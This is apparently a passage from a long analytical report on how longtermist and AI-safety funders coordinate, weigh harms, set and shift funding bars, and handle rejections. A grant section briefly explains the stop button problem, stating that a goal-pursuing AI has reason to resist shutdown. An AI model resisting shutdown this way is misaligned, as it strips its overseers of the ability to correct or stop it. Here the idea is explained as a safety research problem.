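| One supports the favourite, the other a second choice | 12 for the first donor, 16 for the second |
| Each supports their own second choice | 8 for both |
| They split the cost of the favourite and give the rest to their second choices | 14 for both |

Two funders who favour the same project would both much rather split its cost than leave it unfunded, but each would most like the other to pay for all of it. That gives them a reason to hide their plans. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes a real case in which GiveWell wanted a charity called SCI to raise $6.3 million. A donor who hoped it would raise more told GiveWell privately about a planned gift of $1 million. If GiveWell had lowered its recommendations by the same amount, the gift would have added nothing to the total. If the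 donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell chose a target of $6.8 million, halfway between the two totals, so that the donor would lose less by being honest.

GiveWell and Good Ventures also decided against waiting until the end of the year to fill any remaining funding gaps. Had they waited, small donors could not have changed the total any charity received, and would also have had a reason to wait. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman was not persuaded that large funders should commit to splitting costs. He thought the argument for doing so meant treating other donors as adversaries before they had done anything wrong, and did not account for how much larger Good Ventures was than those donors.

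Stein-Perlman calls it "generally uncooperative and bad" to act as a donor of last resort, who pays only if nobody else will. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) objects that this rewards organisations that put their best work at risk over those that spend carefully and protect their main activities. CFAR's 2019 grant complicates this objection. The threat of layoffs was a reason to help, but it arose because CFAR had decided not to ask for money, which Habryka thought was the correct decision. It would be less wasteful for one funder to promise the full amount and reduce its share if another joins, so that the project could start without waiting for the funders to negotiate.

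Sometimes funders avoid the problem by specialising in work that others are unlikely to fund. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* argues that many other funders avoid controversial work, stick to narrow and established research areas, or require a long track record. Other funders have often rejected applicants in these gaps for reasons unrelated to quality, so those rejections are weaker evidence against the applicants than the worked example would suggest.

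Joel Becker looked for gaps of this kind as a Manifund regrantor with a $50,000 budget. He wanted projects that were too small or politically awkward for other funders, or whose founders were little known or didn't realise they should ask for money. He avoided ideas so obvious that someone else would probably support them, such as paying mathematics olympiad medallists to change careers. His grants included $2,500 for Holly Elmore to campaign for a moratorium on frontier AI and $7,200 for Robert Long to study whether AI systems might be conscious. Long and two other grantees asked for funding only because Becker encouraged them to, so he had less reason to worry about earlier refusals.

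He was the first donor to nearly all his projects, and most later received significant money from others. This suggests that he hadn't just picked up what better-informed funders had rejected. It also makes his counterfactual impact harder to judge, because some of the later funders might eventually have found the projects without him. His guesses about what others would fund were good. He passed over several projects he liked because other people could assess them more easily, and grantmakers with more expertise funded all of them. His large professional network helped less than he had expected, and only one of his eight grants came from asking people in it for recommendations.

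### Paying only if others pay

A matching pledge is the opposite of a last-resort policy, because the funder pays only if other donors do too. In the adverse selection example, a project has an 84% chance of being good if you and one other independent evaluator both like it, compared with 50% if you like it but the other evaluator declined it. However, good projects with little appeal to other donors will miss out on the grant.

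In August 2023, Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant to the Long-Term Future Fund with a promise of $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. EA Funds explained that without the match, the money would probably have gone to other grantmaking projects in Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio. A donor's dollar therefore did not simply become three. If a dollar in those other projects was worth *r* times as much as a dollar in the fund, the donor's contribution was worth

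3 − 2*r*

fund dollars. It was worth three if the other projects were useless, two if they were half as good and only one if they were equally good.

By late December the fund had claimed the full match, so other donors had given at least $1.75 million in about four months. EA Funds had expected to raise roughly $720,000 in six months at the existing rate. The match may have attracted some of the extra money, but the fund was also campaigning for donations, and December is a good month for fundraising.

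The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered matching pledges for the first time in 2025. It pledged $8.83 million, about a quarter of the money it recommended, to 29 organisations or projects. Applicants chose their own matching rate, and most chose one dollar for each outside dollar. FAR AI, a research organisation, chose 25 cents, so it needed almost $2.9 million from other donors to claim its full $719,000. Together, the 29 recipients had to raise about $15.4 million to claim their full pledges.

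Applicants had a reason to accept these conditions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that the algorithm first calculates what each organisation would receive without matching and how much the recommenders think that money is worth. It then estimates the value with the required outside donations included, and divides this by the first value to get a "leverage multiplier", which raises the organisation's priority. The fund also hopes that pledges will bring in new donors, make grantees less dependent on it, and let other donors influence how much an organisation gets.

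Stein-Perlman thinks matching pledges are usually deceptive but can be a fine way for funders to share costs. Some of his concern applies to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules, under which a donation counts even if the donor had already promised it or has never heard of the match, provided the money arrives between the announcement and the deadline. An organisation with a $100,000 one-to-one pledge that already expects $100,000 from its regular supporters can therefore claim the whole pledge without attracting any new money. If the algorithm credits the pledge with all $200,000, and every dollar is equally valuable, the multiplier is 2 when it should be 1. Applicants can exclude a regular large donor from the match, which makes it a better test of new support but makes the money harder to claim.

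## How do funders weigh information hazards and other possible harms?

A failed grant usually costs a fund only money, but the Long-Term Future Fund's evaluators have described several ways a grant could leave the field or the world worse off. A project might speed up progress in AI capabilities, spread dangerous information, damage the reputation of AI safety or draw attention to weak ideas.

### The harms that evaluators name

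In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report, Oliver Habryka wrote that he generally thought capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful, had negative value, even when the researchers cared about safety. This was one of his arguments for giving Orpheus Lummis time to study safety before a doctorate, since a conventional academic path could easily lead someone straight into capabilities work.

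In the same round, Nicole Ross pointed out that an incident at a residential camp like AI Safety Camp, such as sexual harassment, would hurt people and could also cause a public relations problem. Habryka worried that the camp might become the main centre of alignment work in Europe, where there were few alternatives, and that the European field could suffer for a long time if the people and events there weren't good enough.

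A project can also misrepresent the field's ideas. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave the economist Anton Korinek $71,500 for a free online course on the economics of transformative AI. Asya Bergal noted that softening longtermist ideas (those that give great weight to the distant future) to reach a wider audience could put off people who would have liked the real ones and attract people who didn't understand them. She thought this was unlikely because Korinek presents concepts carefully.

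Habryka's doubts about Alex Turner's work on impact measures illustrate the concern about weak ideas. In 2019 he wrote that if researchers he trusted had not endorsed Turner's work, he would have worried about the grant diverting attention from better approaches and spreading dubious assumptions. By the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) report, he was more confident that Turner understood the philosophical problems. Three years later, in the payout report by Bergal and colleagues, he described a harm he had not predicted. Turner had been too formal in presenting his theorems about when AI systems seek power, and people had repeatedly read too much into them.

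The AI Risk Mitigation Fund lists false reassurance as a danger. Adam Gleave raised the same concern in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* report when discussing a $55,000 grant to Dan Hendrycks to build a test of whether language models can predict human moral judgements. Gleave warned that a model could do well on the test without being any better aligned, and that researchers might wrongly conclude that the problem of teaching AI systems human values was solved.

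Evaluators often answer a worry of this kind by pointing to the grantee's good judgement, as Bergal did with Korinek and Habryka eventually did with Turner. They seldom estimate how likely the harm is or how large it would be. Habryka gave a probability in 2020, when he recommended $60,000 for Robert Miles's videos about AI safety. He put the chance that it was bad for the alignment field to grow at that time at 5% or more. Rapid growth could make the field harder to coordinate, make bad ideas popular, or bring in too many people without the background or talent to contribute much. If the chance is exactly 5%, the grant has a negative expected value only if the harm in the bad case is more than

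0.95 / 0.05 = 19

times as large as the benefit in the good case. Habryka did not estimate this ratio. He trusted Miles to notice if outreach became harmful and to respond appropriately.

Caleb Parikh cut the estimated value of a grant for Conjecture's workshop in Japan to about a quarter because of two concerns. Parikh distrusted Conjecture's chief executive and worried that the event would give the company more influence. Parikh also worried that Conjecture might have paid for the workshop anyway. Multiplying by a quarter can't make a grant's value negative, so this method leaves out the possibility that giving Conjecture more influence would do more harm than the workshop did good.

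Evaluators also check less carefully when a grant is small. Habryka was unsure how a funder focused on the long-term future should relate to local meetups for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Pressure to recruit people for the funder's causes could encourage organisers to deceive their members. Because the request was only $22,000, he went ahead without fully resolving the question. A small budget limits how much money a fund can waste, but it doesn't limit harm in the same way, because someone with a $5,000 grant can publish a dangerous result as easily as someone with $5 million.

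### Safety research that also advances capabilities

Lummis's grant was meant to steer a researcher away from capabilities work. Safety research that could itself make AI more powerful or help people misuse it is harder to evaluate. In 2023 Parikh recommended $98,000 for Jeffrey Ladish to start Palisade Research, which planned to assess AI risks and explain them to the public, AI companies and governments. Parikh was particularly excited about demonstrations of AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Demonstrations that alarm governments could also give attackers ideas, but Parikh does not discuss this risk in the write-up. Parikh's stated reservation was that Ladish might go into policy work without enough experience, but Parikh was reassured that Ladish was making plans with experienced policy professionals.

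One of the favourite topics in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical proposals is finding inputs that make AI agents pursue goals their developers clearly tried to prevent. Such inputs help developers fix their systems but could also help other people attack them. The funder says developers need to find these failures before AI systems have important roles in the economy, government or the military. Another topic, robust unlearning, aims to reduce a hazard directly by erasing a model's knowledge of subjects such as virology and cybersecurity exploits.

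The overview of Open Philanthropy's call for proposals includes no general test of whether a project would also advance capabilities, though the detailed requirements for each topic are on a separate page. The overview invites designs for new, more transparent language models, which don't have to compete with the leading ones. Open Philanthropy holds these proposals to a high bar but doesn't mention capabilities as a reason.

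The AI Risk Mitigation Fund tries to screen out projects that would speed up AI progress, and Zach Stein-Perlman's 2026 advice rules out hasty decisions on projects that could do serious harm. Neither source gives a rule for projects that make AI both safer and more capable, where funders would most need one.

### Why do information hazards seldom appear?

The Long-Term Future Fund rarely discusses information hazards explicitly in its reports, and the clearest example concerns biology. In 2021 Daniel Eth recommended money for the Legal Priorities Project to hire Suzanne Van Arsdale to study the law on dual-use research, which people can use for both good and harmful purposes. Eth noted that the topic could create information hazards if she handled it poorly. He was reassured because her section of the organisation's research agenda discussed these hazards and because he thought the organisation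 dealt with them well.

In the same round, Eth considered whether BugSeq's technology would help attackers more than defenders. BugSeq, a startup that helps people identify microbes from genetic material, had asked for $37,500. Eth saw clear uses for defence, such as detecting new pathogens early, and no clear uses for attack. He had no background in biosecurity, so he also asked a respected specialist, who thought the technology was generally valuable.

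True information can also do harm by frightening people. Jonas Vollmer raised this possibility about Josh Jacobson's plan to research ways of protecting people's lives, though he did not call it an information hazard. Vollmer guessed that an earthquake in San Francisco had a 2% chance of happening each year and would kill 0.03% of the population, and that 30% of those deaths were preventable. The preventable risk to each resident was therefore

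0.02 × 0.0003 × 0.3 ≈ 2 in a million per year.

Detailed reports on such small risks could make readers anxious and lead organisations to waste time on precautions. Vollmer voted for the grant anyway.

The fund has also paid for research on information hazards themselves. In 2020 Habryka recommended $25,000 for Will Bradshaw to study how people should make decisions about them, because he thought there was little public work on this. When the coronavirus pandemic began, Bradshaw asked whether he could use the grant to work on the pandemic instead, and the fund let him choose. In the same report, Helen Toner recommended $100,000 for MIRI, which had decided to keep much of its research private for strategic reasons. Toner wrote that the secrecy made MIRI hard to evaluate, but did not discuss whether it made the research safer.

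Other write-ups don't discuss information hazards, even where one might expect it. Habryka (2019) recommended $30,000 for Kyle Fish to identify gaps in technical work on biosecurity. A list of gaps could interest an attacker as well as a defender, but Habryka doesn't mention this risk in his explanation. He had consulted several biosecurity researchers, who may well have considered it, and he said he had little time for detailed write-ups that round.

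Published rationales would understate the role of information hazards even if evaluators often considered them. An evaluator can't explain exactly why a result is dangerous without helping to spread it. If the danger is serious enough, a fund refuses the grant and publishes nothing. It can also refer sensitive requests to private donors, who don't have to report their grants. The Long-Term Future Fund was letting grantees opt out of public write-ups by the time of its *July 2021* report (2021), and it left two grants out of its December report at the applicants' request (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021). Among grantees funded between May 2023 and March 2024, 13 asked for no public report and another 25 asked for anonymity; the 13 received $529,819 in total (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*).

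These omissions probably explain only a small part of the lack of published discussion, because fund staff attribute only a small minority of privacy requests to information hazards. Unpublished refusals may explain more, but nobody outside the fund can count them.

### The unilateralist's curse

A fund that refuses a dangerous project can't stop another funder from paying for it. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can go ahead with something, the most optimistic person decides whether it happens, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated its value.

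Suppose a project would do harm, with a true value of −1, and five funders estimate its value as −2.1, −1.6, −1.0, −0.7 and +0.3. The average estimate is very close to the true value, and four of the funders decline, but the fifth funds the project and it goes ahead. This can happen even if no funder is careless or badly motivated, and the risk rises with the number of funders.

The table shows how much the approval rule matters for a harmful project worth −1 and a beneficial one worth +1. Each funder's estimate of a project's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and each funder approves a project if its estimate is above zero.

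| Who must approve | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead | Chance that the beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The only funder | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five funders | 58% | Over 99% |
| At least two of five | 18% | Over 99% |
| At least three of five | 3% | 97% |

In this example, asking for a second opinion prevents most of the harm and has almost no downside. Real funders would gain less because they share advisers and information. If all five relied on one person's estimate, they would behave like a single funder, so a second approval would add nothing. They would fund fewer harmful projects than five independent funders, but would also miss 16% of the beneficial ones. Linchuan Zhang worries about the curse but still welcomes new grantmakers, partly because funders who coordinate closely may make the same mistakes and overlook unusual projects that turn out to be excellent.

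The Long-Term Future Fund tends to back a project that one manager loves and the others feel neutral about, which favours the most optimistic manager. But in 2019 any manager could veto a grant, which protected against one person's error. Funders can't veto each other's grants. When the charity that housed the fund declined Lauren Lee's project on burnout, a private donor paid for it. That project wasn't obviously dangerous, but a donor could fund a dangerous one in the same way.

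The unilateralist's curse matters most when the harm is irreversible. If one donor pays a researcher to publish a dangerous result, nobody can make it secret again, whereas the other donors lose nothing if one overpays for a mediocre workshop.

### How bad are the worst outcomes?

When a Manifund representative compared grantmaking to early-stage investment, in reply to Zhang's August 2023 post on adverse selection, another reader objected that an investor can lose only the money invested. A grantmaker could support someone who does combative, unconvincing outreach or who makes bad decisions about information hazards, and the damage could greatly exceed the grant. A member of the team behind Manifold, the prediction market, answered with two imaginary portfolios of 100 projects, in which 95 projects achieve roughly nothing. The first has one success worth 1,000 and four harms of 100 each:

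1,000 − (4 × 100) = +600.

The second has two successes worth 1,000 and three harms of 1,000 each:

(2 × 1,000) − (3 × 1,000) = −1,000.

The second portfolio has twice as many successes and fewer harmful projects, yet it does more harm than good, only because each of its harms is larger. If each harm in the second portfolio were 100, its total would be +1,700, and if each harm in the first were 1,000, the first portfolio's total would be −3,000.

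The value of screening changes in the same way. Imagine a check that catches half of the harmful projects but also rejects one success in five. On average, it would leave the first portfolio at

(0.8 × 1,000) − (0.5 × 400) = +600,

exactly where it started, so any time spent on the check would be wasted. In the second portfolio the result would be

(0.8 × 2,000) − (0.5 × 3,000) = +100,

an improvement of 1,100. Two funders could therefore agree about how accurate a check is and how often projects do harm, and still reasonably disagree about whether to use it.

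The Manifold team member's intuition was that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that the best often look unimpressive at first. Manifold itself had looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for grants, and the startup investor Y Combinator had turned it down. This is some evidence that strict screening can reject promising projects, but it doesn't show how much harm the worst projects do. Nobody has measured that, and doing so would be difficult because harms are often less visible than successes. A grantee will usually tell the fund about a well-received paper, but an AI company that used the paper to build a more powerful system would have little reason to mention it.

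### What caution costs

Zhang has described an application that sounded promising but came from someone whose history and earlier work raised some concerns. Zhang tried to investigate further, but soon learned that another grantmaker had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. Zhang concluded that too much caution can have serious downsides, or even do more harm than good.

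Zhang altered some details in such accounts to protect the applicants, and one case can't show how often warning signs are misleading. A good outcome also doesn't prove that the concern was unreasonable, since a 20% risk causes no harm four times out of five. But such evidence is hard to get. If the other grantmaker had also waited, the project might never have happened, and Zhang would not have learned that the worries were unfounded. Funders can see when an applicant they trusted causes trouble, but they rarely see what a rejected applicant would have done, so their experience will tend to make them too cautious.

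Suppose one in ten applicants with similar warning signs would do serious harm and the other nine would do useful work. Rejecting all ten makes sense only if the harm is more than nine times the average benefit from one of the others. The harm could be that large if a project might publish a dangerous result, but this is much less likely if a researcher with a slightly worrying work history wants a year's salary to study a harmless question.

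## What do rejections reveal, and how does the bar move?

Most people who apply to an alignment funder get nothing, and published grant rationales leave them out. The Long-Term Future Fund does publish how many applications it turns down. Between January 2022 and April 2023 it accepted 37.4% of applications, according to Bergal and colleagues, or 50.0% of those that survived a first look. These two rates imply that the managers refused about a quarter of all applications at first sight:

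1 − 0.374 / 0.500 ≈ 25%.

Linch's 2022 essay had suggested the share might be more than half, so some applications with no plausible way to improve the long-term future may have got a full assessment anyway.

Over the next 11 months, the fund accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 19.3% (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, *May 2023 to March 2024*, 2024). Excluding the 153 it rejected at first sight, the rate was 23.7%, less than half the earlier figure. The table also includes ACX Grants and two funders of AI safety research. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs ACX Grants, which funds many kinds of projects, and describes it in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025).

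| Programme | Applications | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | Total not given | 327 paid | 37.4% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19.3% |
| AI Safety Fund, December 2025 | Over 100 | 11 | Under 11% |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 60 | Under 7.5% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6.4% |

These rates are weak evidence of how strict each funder is, because the applicants differ. They also depend on what a funder counts. Bergal and colleagues report an average of 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, or nearly 1,200 over the 16 months. Dividing the 327 paid grants by that total gives about 28%, so the published 37.4% must leave out some applications, perhaps those that applicants withdrew or managers had not yet decided on. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund separately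 reported 263 grants from 878 applications in the year to March 2023, which is 30%.

The fall after April 2023 is too large for such differences to explain. Managers had raised the funding bar at the end of 2022, when less money was available, and Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. Applied to the 50.0% acceptance rate, that would leave

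0.500 × (1 − 0.28) = 36%.

The actual rate was 23.7%, so this one increase accounts for roughly half of the drop. This estimate is crude because the 50.0% already includes a few months under the higher bar. Further increases during 2023 probably explain much of the rest, although weaker applications would also have lowered the rate. The fund reduced spending by making fewer grants, 13 a month instead of 20, while the average grant stayed at about $37,000 to $38,000.

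### What was wrong with the refused projects?

In the August 2023 post on adverse selection, Linchuan Zhang explained why the fund does not publish its reasons for refusing particular people. Some assessments contain private information that managers can't share even with other funders. Writing up refusals takes time, may be politically unwise, and can look like an attack on people with less power than the fund. Managers also don't want others to treat their subjective choices as official verdicts and copy them. The risk of public criticism could also discourage promising people from applying.

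The worry about copying is serious in a field where several funders may already be repeating one adviser's opinion. But if the fund keeps quiet, other funders may not learn that it has refused a project. Zhang notes that they often don't think to ask, and that applicants don't always tell them. None of the reasons for keeping quiet rules out publishing the number of refusals by cause, which would identify nobody.

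Zhang instead described some disguised cases, sometimes merging several into one. Seven of them are refusals with a stated reason.

Two rejections concerned the quality of academic work. One academic proposed a safety project in a field none of the managers knew. Zhang found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said the supposedly new line of research was common. Another applicant wanted to re-examine AI safety from the viewpoint of a discipline rarely represented in the field. An acquaintance in that discipline didn't know the applicant's specialism but thought the published work lacked rigour by the discipline's usual standards.

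A third application was full of buzzwords and came with a few endorsements from community members. The managers read it carefully and discussed it, but could not tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. Endorsements helped several of the approved grants in the earlier tally, but they were not enough here.

The fund rejected two applicants because of their earlier grants. One had produced nothing from a research grant, not even a negative result, and had not explained why. The other had produced results, but the managers thought they were too mediocre to justify more money. Zhang thought mediocre results were perhaps the most common reason for rejection on the list.

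The last two refusals concerned competence and integrity. In one, another grantmaker told Zhang about serious problems with a project leader's professional competence, which mattered more than usual because the leader wanted to work in a sensitive field. In the other, a colleague had heard rumours about an applicant, and Zhang investigated and found enough warning signs to refuse. Zhang's examples of such signs include credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, harm to people at work and broken contracts.

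Only the third refusal appears to have depended mainly on a careful reading of the proposal. In two cases the managers relied on experience with an earlier grant, and in the other four they learned the decisive fact from somebody else. An outsider who had read all seven applications could therefore have thought most of the refusals were mistaken. The cases can't show how common each cause is, because Zhang chose them partly for their relevance to possible harm and partly because they were interesting.

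Zhang wrote that most refusals happen simply because managers don't expect the results to justify the cost. In the 2022 essay, Zhang had said that the usual problem with serious applications was that the applicants lacked competence or skills. Both can be true, since a less able applicant will probably achieve less with the same money. But "not worth the cost" explains little, because it only restates that the application fell below the funding bar. A rejected applicant would still not know whether the managers doubted the idea, the person or the budget.

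### Invented grants near the bar

The Long-Term Future Fund has tried to show donors where its bar lies by publishing three sets of invented grants modelled on real applications. The first, from August 2023, is the list that sorts grants by the budget the fund would need. Caleb Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by average score, on the same scale as the ARM Fund's. He then added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring, and grouped the applications by the total budget needed to reach them. Parikh and Zhang picked some at random from each group, and Zhang altered and blended them into 20 grants. The table gives one for each budget the fund described.

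| Money for six months | Lowest average score funded | A grant the fund could add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Not given | Four-month fellowship for a senior contractor at a leading AI safety institution ($40,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A year's work on a new way of interpreting AI systems, by a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning ($120,000) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Spanish translation of a series of blog posts about the importance of this century ($15,000) |
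| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year's move into agent foundations by a computer scientist whose earlier grant had no substantial results ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | A master's degree in conflict and security with a focus on AI ($75,000) |

The fund's bar was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 when the post appeared. The computer scientist in the $7.5 million row has much the same weakness as one of the refused applicants Zhang described, an earlier grant with little to show for it. The fund would overlook that weakness at a bar of 2.0 but not at 2.5, so the same weakness can be a minor reservation one year and an honest reason for refusal the next.

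Zhang described a more common borderline case, in which a recent graduate of a leading university asks for a stipend to do independent research. The applicant is keen, somewhat above average, and perhaps has an enthusiastic mentor, but the managers don't find the proposal compelling. Zhang thought the typical application of this kind would fall slightly below a bar of 2.5 and just above a bar of 2.0. The same graduate would therefore have had a good chance in the summer of 2022 but a poor one a year later.

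Managers score applications mainly to judge whether they will reach the threshold, and they score less carefully when the answer is obvious, so the scores don't measure value per dollar. A score of 2.9 doesn't mean 45% more value than a 2.0. If managers have the current threshold in mind when they score, a 2.4 from early 2022 may not mean the same as a 2.4 from late 2023. Bergal and colleagues explicitly assumed that scores were consistent when they estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of earlier grants, so that estimate could be wrong if scoring changed over time. The fund would refuse a project that it expected to do more harm than good, however much money it had.

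In November 2023 Parikh published a second set, covering ten grants, totaling $467,000, that the fund had very narrowly rejected. The projects included four months of research on how Australia could withstand a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere ($25,000) and an immigration lawyer for a British policy researcher who had informal job offers from the American government ($10,000). Parikh mentioned a few weaknesses. For example, one applicant who wanted $50,000 to build lie detectors for language models had used an earlier, smaller grant fairly successfully, but the results were not among the best 5% from the previous year's grantees.

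One reader of this list asked to see some grants from just above the bar and learned that they would look much the same. Another pointed out that if an applicant accepted 80% of the requested salary, the project's value per dollar would rise by a quarter (1/0.8 = 1.25), which might be enough to bring a marginal grant over the bar. The fund makes such offers fairly regularly, but a 20% cut often makes the grant less attractive than the applicant's other options.

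By the next payout report, the bar had fallen. Zhang and colleagues told donors to think of the ten rejected grants as ones the fund "will narrowly accept" in the following months, though nobody had improved the proposals or found new evidence about the applicants.

The third set is the least informative. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* (2024) describes nine grants that the fund "narrowly rejected or accepted" in the previous six months, but doesn't say which were which. Every description is favourable. One applicant, who wanted $105,000 to work on standards for screening DNA orders, had advised major manufacturers and seen international consortiums adopt proposed guidelines. A community-building group in Southeast Asia, which wanted $50,000, had grown from 20 members to more than 250. A researcher with a full-time job had published at major machine-learning conferences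 and wanted $6,000 to spend weekends replacing parts of a neural network with readable computer programs.

A reader of the post asked which of the nine projects had passed. The closing lines don't settle this, because they describe all nine as "at or just below" the current threshold. Even a list of verdicts would not explain the managers' decisions, because the descriptions give the case for each project but none of the doubts. If the DNA project was rejected and the weekend project passed, the reason might have been the price, the applicant's character, another funder's interest or a manager's low opinion of the research plan, all of which would fit the published text.

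The posts were appeals for donations, so they naturally present the projects attractively, and disguising the applicants requires removing some detail. But the first set also appealed for money and still mentioned that one applicant's earlier grant had led nowhere. Such doubts are easy to publish about an invented person, and they tell readers more than another achievement would.

### How money moves the bar

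The bar at the Long-Term Future Fund has depended on donations from the beginning. In February 2019 one large donation more than doubled the money available, to about $1.2 million, more than the fund had given away in its whole history. The fund kept applications open for another week and announced that it could now consider more ambitious projects, larger teams and many more small grants. In the round that followed, Oliver Habryka wrote his long rationales of April 2019, including those for the olympiad books and for several little-known researchers. Having an unusual amount of money to give may be one reason he and his colleagues were willing to take such chances.

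Funding became far more abundant in 2021 and 2022, partly because of donors connected with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and much scarcer after FTX collapsed in November 2022. By July 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had less than $1 million in reserve and was spending about that much every month. Bergal and colleagues report that the fund put on hold roughly the lowest-scoring 40% of the grants above its bar. The bar peaked around September 2023 and returned to about its early 2023 level after donors had claimed all of Open Philanthropy's matching offer.

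The Survival and Flourishing Fund went through a similar change. When Zvi Mowshowitz first served as a recommender there in 2021, he saw few great opportunities and could give money to everything he thought deserved it. In *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), he wrote that he returned in 2024 to "an embarrassment of riches". Applications had more than doubled and were consistently better, and almost every organisation wanted to expand. In 2025 he found still more good applicants, many of them growing faster than the fund could support. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he wrote that the fund had more money that year and much better opportunities, but that he would gladly have given his choices far more than the round could pay.

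This is one person's impression, and his ideas about what matters may have changed along with the applicants. If he is right, an organisation that narrowly missed funding in 2024 could easily have been better than one that received it in 2021. Funders had more money in 2026, but grants were still harder to get than in 2021 because the number of good projects had grown even faster.

A good project may also be rejected because nobody had time to understand it. Each recommender in the 2026 round had a nominal 30 hours for more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent longer, sometimes several times longer in past rounds, and still thought the process was breaking down. Astral Codex Ten gives lack of time to understand a project as one reason for its refusals in 2025, along with conflicts of interest and lack of money. A more generous donor can immediately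 lower the bar for value per dollar, but finding and training people who can read the applications takes much longer.

### The $100,000 video game

In July 2022, when funding was near its most abundant, the Long-Term Future Fund approved $100,000 for a small studio, Lone Pine Games, to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem. The problem is how to design an AI system that neither resists being switched off nor tries to get somebody to press the button. A system pursuing a goal has a reason to resist, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. The game was meant to explain this to the public and to people working in science and engineering.

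Almost two years later, Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, looked for the game and found no trace of it outside the fund's own records. The studio had released one earlier game, a city-building simulation called *NewCity*, but had since stopped developing it and published its source code. Nicolae doubted that even a finished game would have achieved much, because Robert Miles had already explained the problem clearly in two videos in 2017. For the same money, a donor could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives or paid for around 4,000 cataract operations. Nicolae also claimed to have found many other cases, some of them worse, including digital creators who had produced hardly anything and independent researchers who had not published a paper. According to Nicolae, donors expected analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's and weren't getting it.

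Habryka, who had been the main evaluator, replied that he probably wouldn't make the grant now, partly because the studio seemed to have produced so little and partly because money had become scarcer. The first reason relies on hindsight and the second reflects a higher bar for funding, so neither means he thought the decision was wrong when he made it. He still considered games a promising way to explain safety ideas. He argued that most early software ventures come to nothing, and that $100,000 pays for only about two to five months of a competent engineer's time at market rates. He told donors who wanted GiveWell's level of rigour not to give to the Long-Term Future Fund, because nobody could offer that rigour for work on the long-term future.

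Another fund manager was much less hopeful about games. A well-known game in which the player runs an AI that turns everything into paperclips had attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days and conveyed the central ideas faithfully, yet this manager knew of nobody who had taken up safety work because of it. The manager expected most applicants to make a worse game or never finish one, so they were even less likely to draw people into the field. Habryka answered that several people had told him they first met safety ideas through the paperclip game, and he guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. Both managers had worked for the same fund, and neither had survey data.

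Readers of Nicolae's post raised two further points. One was that the fund could not have spent the money on malaria or cataracts, because its donors had given it for the long-term future. The fair comparison is with the other applications the managers were considering in July 2022, which outsiders can't see. The other was that hits-based giving is a much better excuse for a game that nobody plays than for one that was never finished. Whether a game finds an audience is largely luck, but a funder should usually be able to count on the game being finished. The second point is the stronger part of the complaint, although the studio had released a game before, so its failure to finish this one was not obviously foreseeable.

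The fund could have limited its loss by paying in stages, as it had done with some other grants. A manager wrote that this might have been a good idea here, and that a similar grant today would probably tie payments to concrete results. Agreeing on those results could double the time an evaluation takes. The manager was reluctant to demand a refund from someone who had worked the promised hours, and believed that this grantee had done so.

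The grant may have been reasonable in 2022 and become unreasonable as money ran short, or it may have been a mistake from the start. One commenter, who defended speculative grants in general, guessed that the game had not deserved to pass the 2022 bar either. The fund needs to change how it evaluates games only if the grant was a mistake. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without the managers' scores from July 2022 and a rationale from the same month.

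### Comparing decisions from different years

A moving bar also distorts comparisons between whole groups of grants. Suppose 100 applications all cost the same, their value is spread evenly between 0 and 10 units per dollar, and evaluators judge each one perfectly. If they fund everything above 5 in a rich year and everything above 7.5 in a poor year, they accept about 50% and 25% of applications, close to the Long-Term Future Fund's 50.0% and 23.7%.

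| Bar | Applications funded | Average value of those funded | Average value of those refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units per dollar | 50 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 units per dollar | 25 | 8.75 | 3.75 |

Both the funded and the refused projects are better on average in the poor year, although neither the applicants nor the evaluators have changed. Somebody who checked only the results of past grants would think the managers had become wiser, while somebody who saw only the refusals would think they had become careless, because the average refused project is now 50% better than before.

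The applicants also change. The Long-Term Future Fund reported unusually many and unusually good applications in 2023, just as its money ran low. Managers can also move the bar for a single topic, as they did for mechanistic interpretability. These changes affect how to read the earlier tally of 23 write-ups, because its 2019 grants came just after a windfall, while its 2024 report covers the months when the bar was highest. If evaluators give different reasons in the two reports, they may have changed their minds about what matters, or they may have needed different arguments to justify grants against a different bar.

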